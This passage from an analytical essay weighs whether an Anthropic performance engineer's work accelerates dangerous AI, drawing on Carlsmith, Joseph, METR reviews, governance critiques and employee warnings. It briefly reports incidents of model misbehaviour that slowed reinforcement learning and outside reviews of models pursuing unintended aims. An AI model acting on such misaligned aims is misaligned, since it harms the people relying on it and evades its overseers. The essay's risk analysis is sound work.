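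Carlsmith accepts far more of the critics' case. He left the charitable funder Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how it should behave. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks Anthropic could be responsible. He believes nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The most promising plan he knows is to get lucky, or to have weaker AIs solve the problem very quickly while people struggle to check their work.

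Hume does not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justify the risk of building it. He sees only one viable reason to try, which is that someone else might build it anyway, and he would prefer an enforced halt until researchers understand much more. He joined Anthropic because a frontier lab can do some useful work better than outsiders can, such as studying alarming behaviour in its strongest models and publishing the results. He felt worse about a world without Anthropic than about the present one, but was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He warned that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing.

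Hume has not endorsed these views, and they only partly apply to his job. Carlsmith thinks a person can do good even at a harmful company if their own work pushes in a better direction, and he gives safety researchers such as Perez as examples. He also thinks that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the organization is already doing, which is almost exactly what a performance engineer does. If Anthropic makes the world more dangerous overall, making its training faster probably does too. Hume's reasoning therefore depends more than Carlsmith's on whether the company does more good than harm.

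### Better models or more time

The closer dangerous AI is, the more safety researchers must speed up to make up for a lost month. Suppose it is 60 months away and a set of speedups brings it one month closer. Safety researchers must then work about 1.7% faster to get as much done in 59 months. If only a quarter of them benefit from the better models, that quarter must work about 7% faster. With only 12 months left, losing one would require the whole field to work 9% faster, or that quarter to work 36% faster.

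These numbers are only illustrative, and are based on every month of research being equally useful. Joseph expects researchers to choose their problems best in the last year before AI reaches human level, because they will be studying systems close to the ones that matter. This favours having strong models. But he also told 80,000 Hours that some research has to be done in sequence, which favours having more time. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why Anthropic needed a Claude 4 when researchers still had so much to learn from Claude 3. Joseph agreed there was plenty to do with existing models.

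By September 2026, the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had reported slowing their reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, after a series of incidents of model misbehavior (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). This suggests that their safety work then needed time more urgently than it needed stronger models. It is weaker evidence about what safety work needed in December 2023, when Hume gave his reasons and models could do much less.

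Faster training may also speed up AI development more than it first appears to, because better models help engineers build the next ones. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how far this had gone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

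Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. It is therefore hard to say how much sooner dangerous systems would arrive because of one more speedup.

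### Whether someone else would have done the work

Joseph told 80,000 Hours that an employee who refuses to do harmful work achieves little, because "someone else will just do it". This defence is hard to reconcile with the shortage of specialists that Hume described. The harder Hume was to replace, the more he helped Anthropic and the more responsibility he bears for any acceleration. Being easy to replace reduces both the good and the harm a person does in a job, but it can't make a harmful job beneficial.

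Most people are partly replaceable. Suppose Anthropic would have needed six months to replace Hume, with someone 80% as productive. Over three years, he would have added those six months of work plus a fifth of the remaining 30 months, for a total of 12 months, or a third of what he did.

The real figure could be higher. In May 2024 Joseph said that people and time limited Anthropic more than chips or data did, and that he was hiring quite a few performance engineers. This is good evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show how long the company would have taken to find an engineer comparable to Hume.

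Hume's recruiting may matter more than his own programming. His hiring test, which didn't require a background in AI, helped Anthropic take on dozens of people. An engineer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic weakens a rival, whereas one who comes from another industry adds to the total number of people making AI more capable. The objection that helping Anthropic accelerates AI is therefore harder to answer for Hume's recruiting than for his own work. No figures are known for how many of his recruits would otherwise have joined another AI company.

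Anthropic itself may also be replaceable. Joseph guessed that if it dissolved and its staff joined other labs, those labs would not slow down or become much more cautious. His guess was more plausible by the time Hume gave his reasons than when the founders were building GPT-3. Joseph recalled that perhaps tens of people worked on large language models in 2021 and thousands by 2024, and that ChatGPT had brought heavy commercial pressure in between. He still thought Anthropic added to the pressure, though he didn't know how much.

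Any company can make this excuse, and if they all do, none of them will stop. Carlsmith replied that some competitors seem determined to continue regardless, so they would not stop if Anthropic did. *Pacing the Frontier*, which Hume signed, also says that no company could slow down alone. But this is only an argument against stopping alone, and a company can continue without trying to go faster.

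### Whether Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, soon after Hume arrived, and used it for safety research before releasing it. Carlsmith considers this kind of restraint genuine, but he also notes evidence that some early investors believed Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on its rivals' models. Hume had given his reasons three months earlier, before Anthropic took the lead.

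The company has since weakened its formal commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reviewed complaints by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies. Under the third version of its scaling policy, Anthropic no longer commits to slowing or stopping on its own when it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He answered the complaints by listing other choices Anthropic had made, including support for California's AI safety law SB 53, strict safeguards against biological weapons and a delay to the Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepted that these choices had required large sacrifices, but thought that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic little choice.

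Other critics doubt that Anthropic's governance could force it to stop. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect the company's mission, appoints some of its directors. A commenter on Carlsmith's post understood that the trust controlled three of the five board seats in November 2024. Investors alone could not then dismiss Amodei, but a large enough majority of shareholders might have been able to change the trust's powers first. The critics also accuse Anthropic of trying to weaken safety bills in California and New York while claiming to support regulation.

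In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, outside evaluators Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that its July 2026 models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

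This matters for performance work because faster training erodes the protection that models' limited abilities provide. Anthropic itself noted in its *Risk Report* (2026) that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. The METR review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages from it, but did neither.

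Some of the company's researchers are less reassured. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that two current Anthropic employees had publicly agreed with him. Resigning over this makes Coxon's alarm more credible, but three people's views don't show what most of the staff believed.

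Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published that November. Mills reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some feared executives would put profit first. The sources were anonymous, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

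The models were still unreleased, which is some evidence of restraint. But a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

Employees who own shares may also lose money if the company holds back. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now, while acknowledging the conflict of interest. He thinks Anthropic may one day need to drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would. If he concludes that joining was a mistake, he intends to admit it and leave. Hume has not said publicly what would make him stop.
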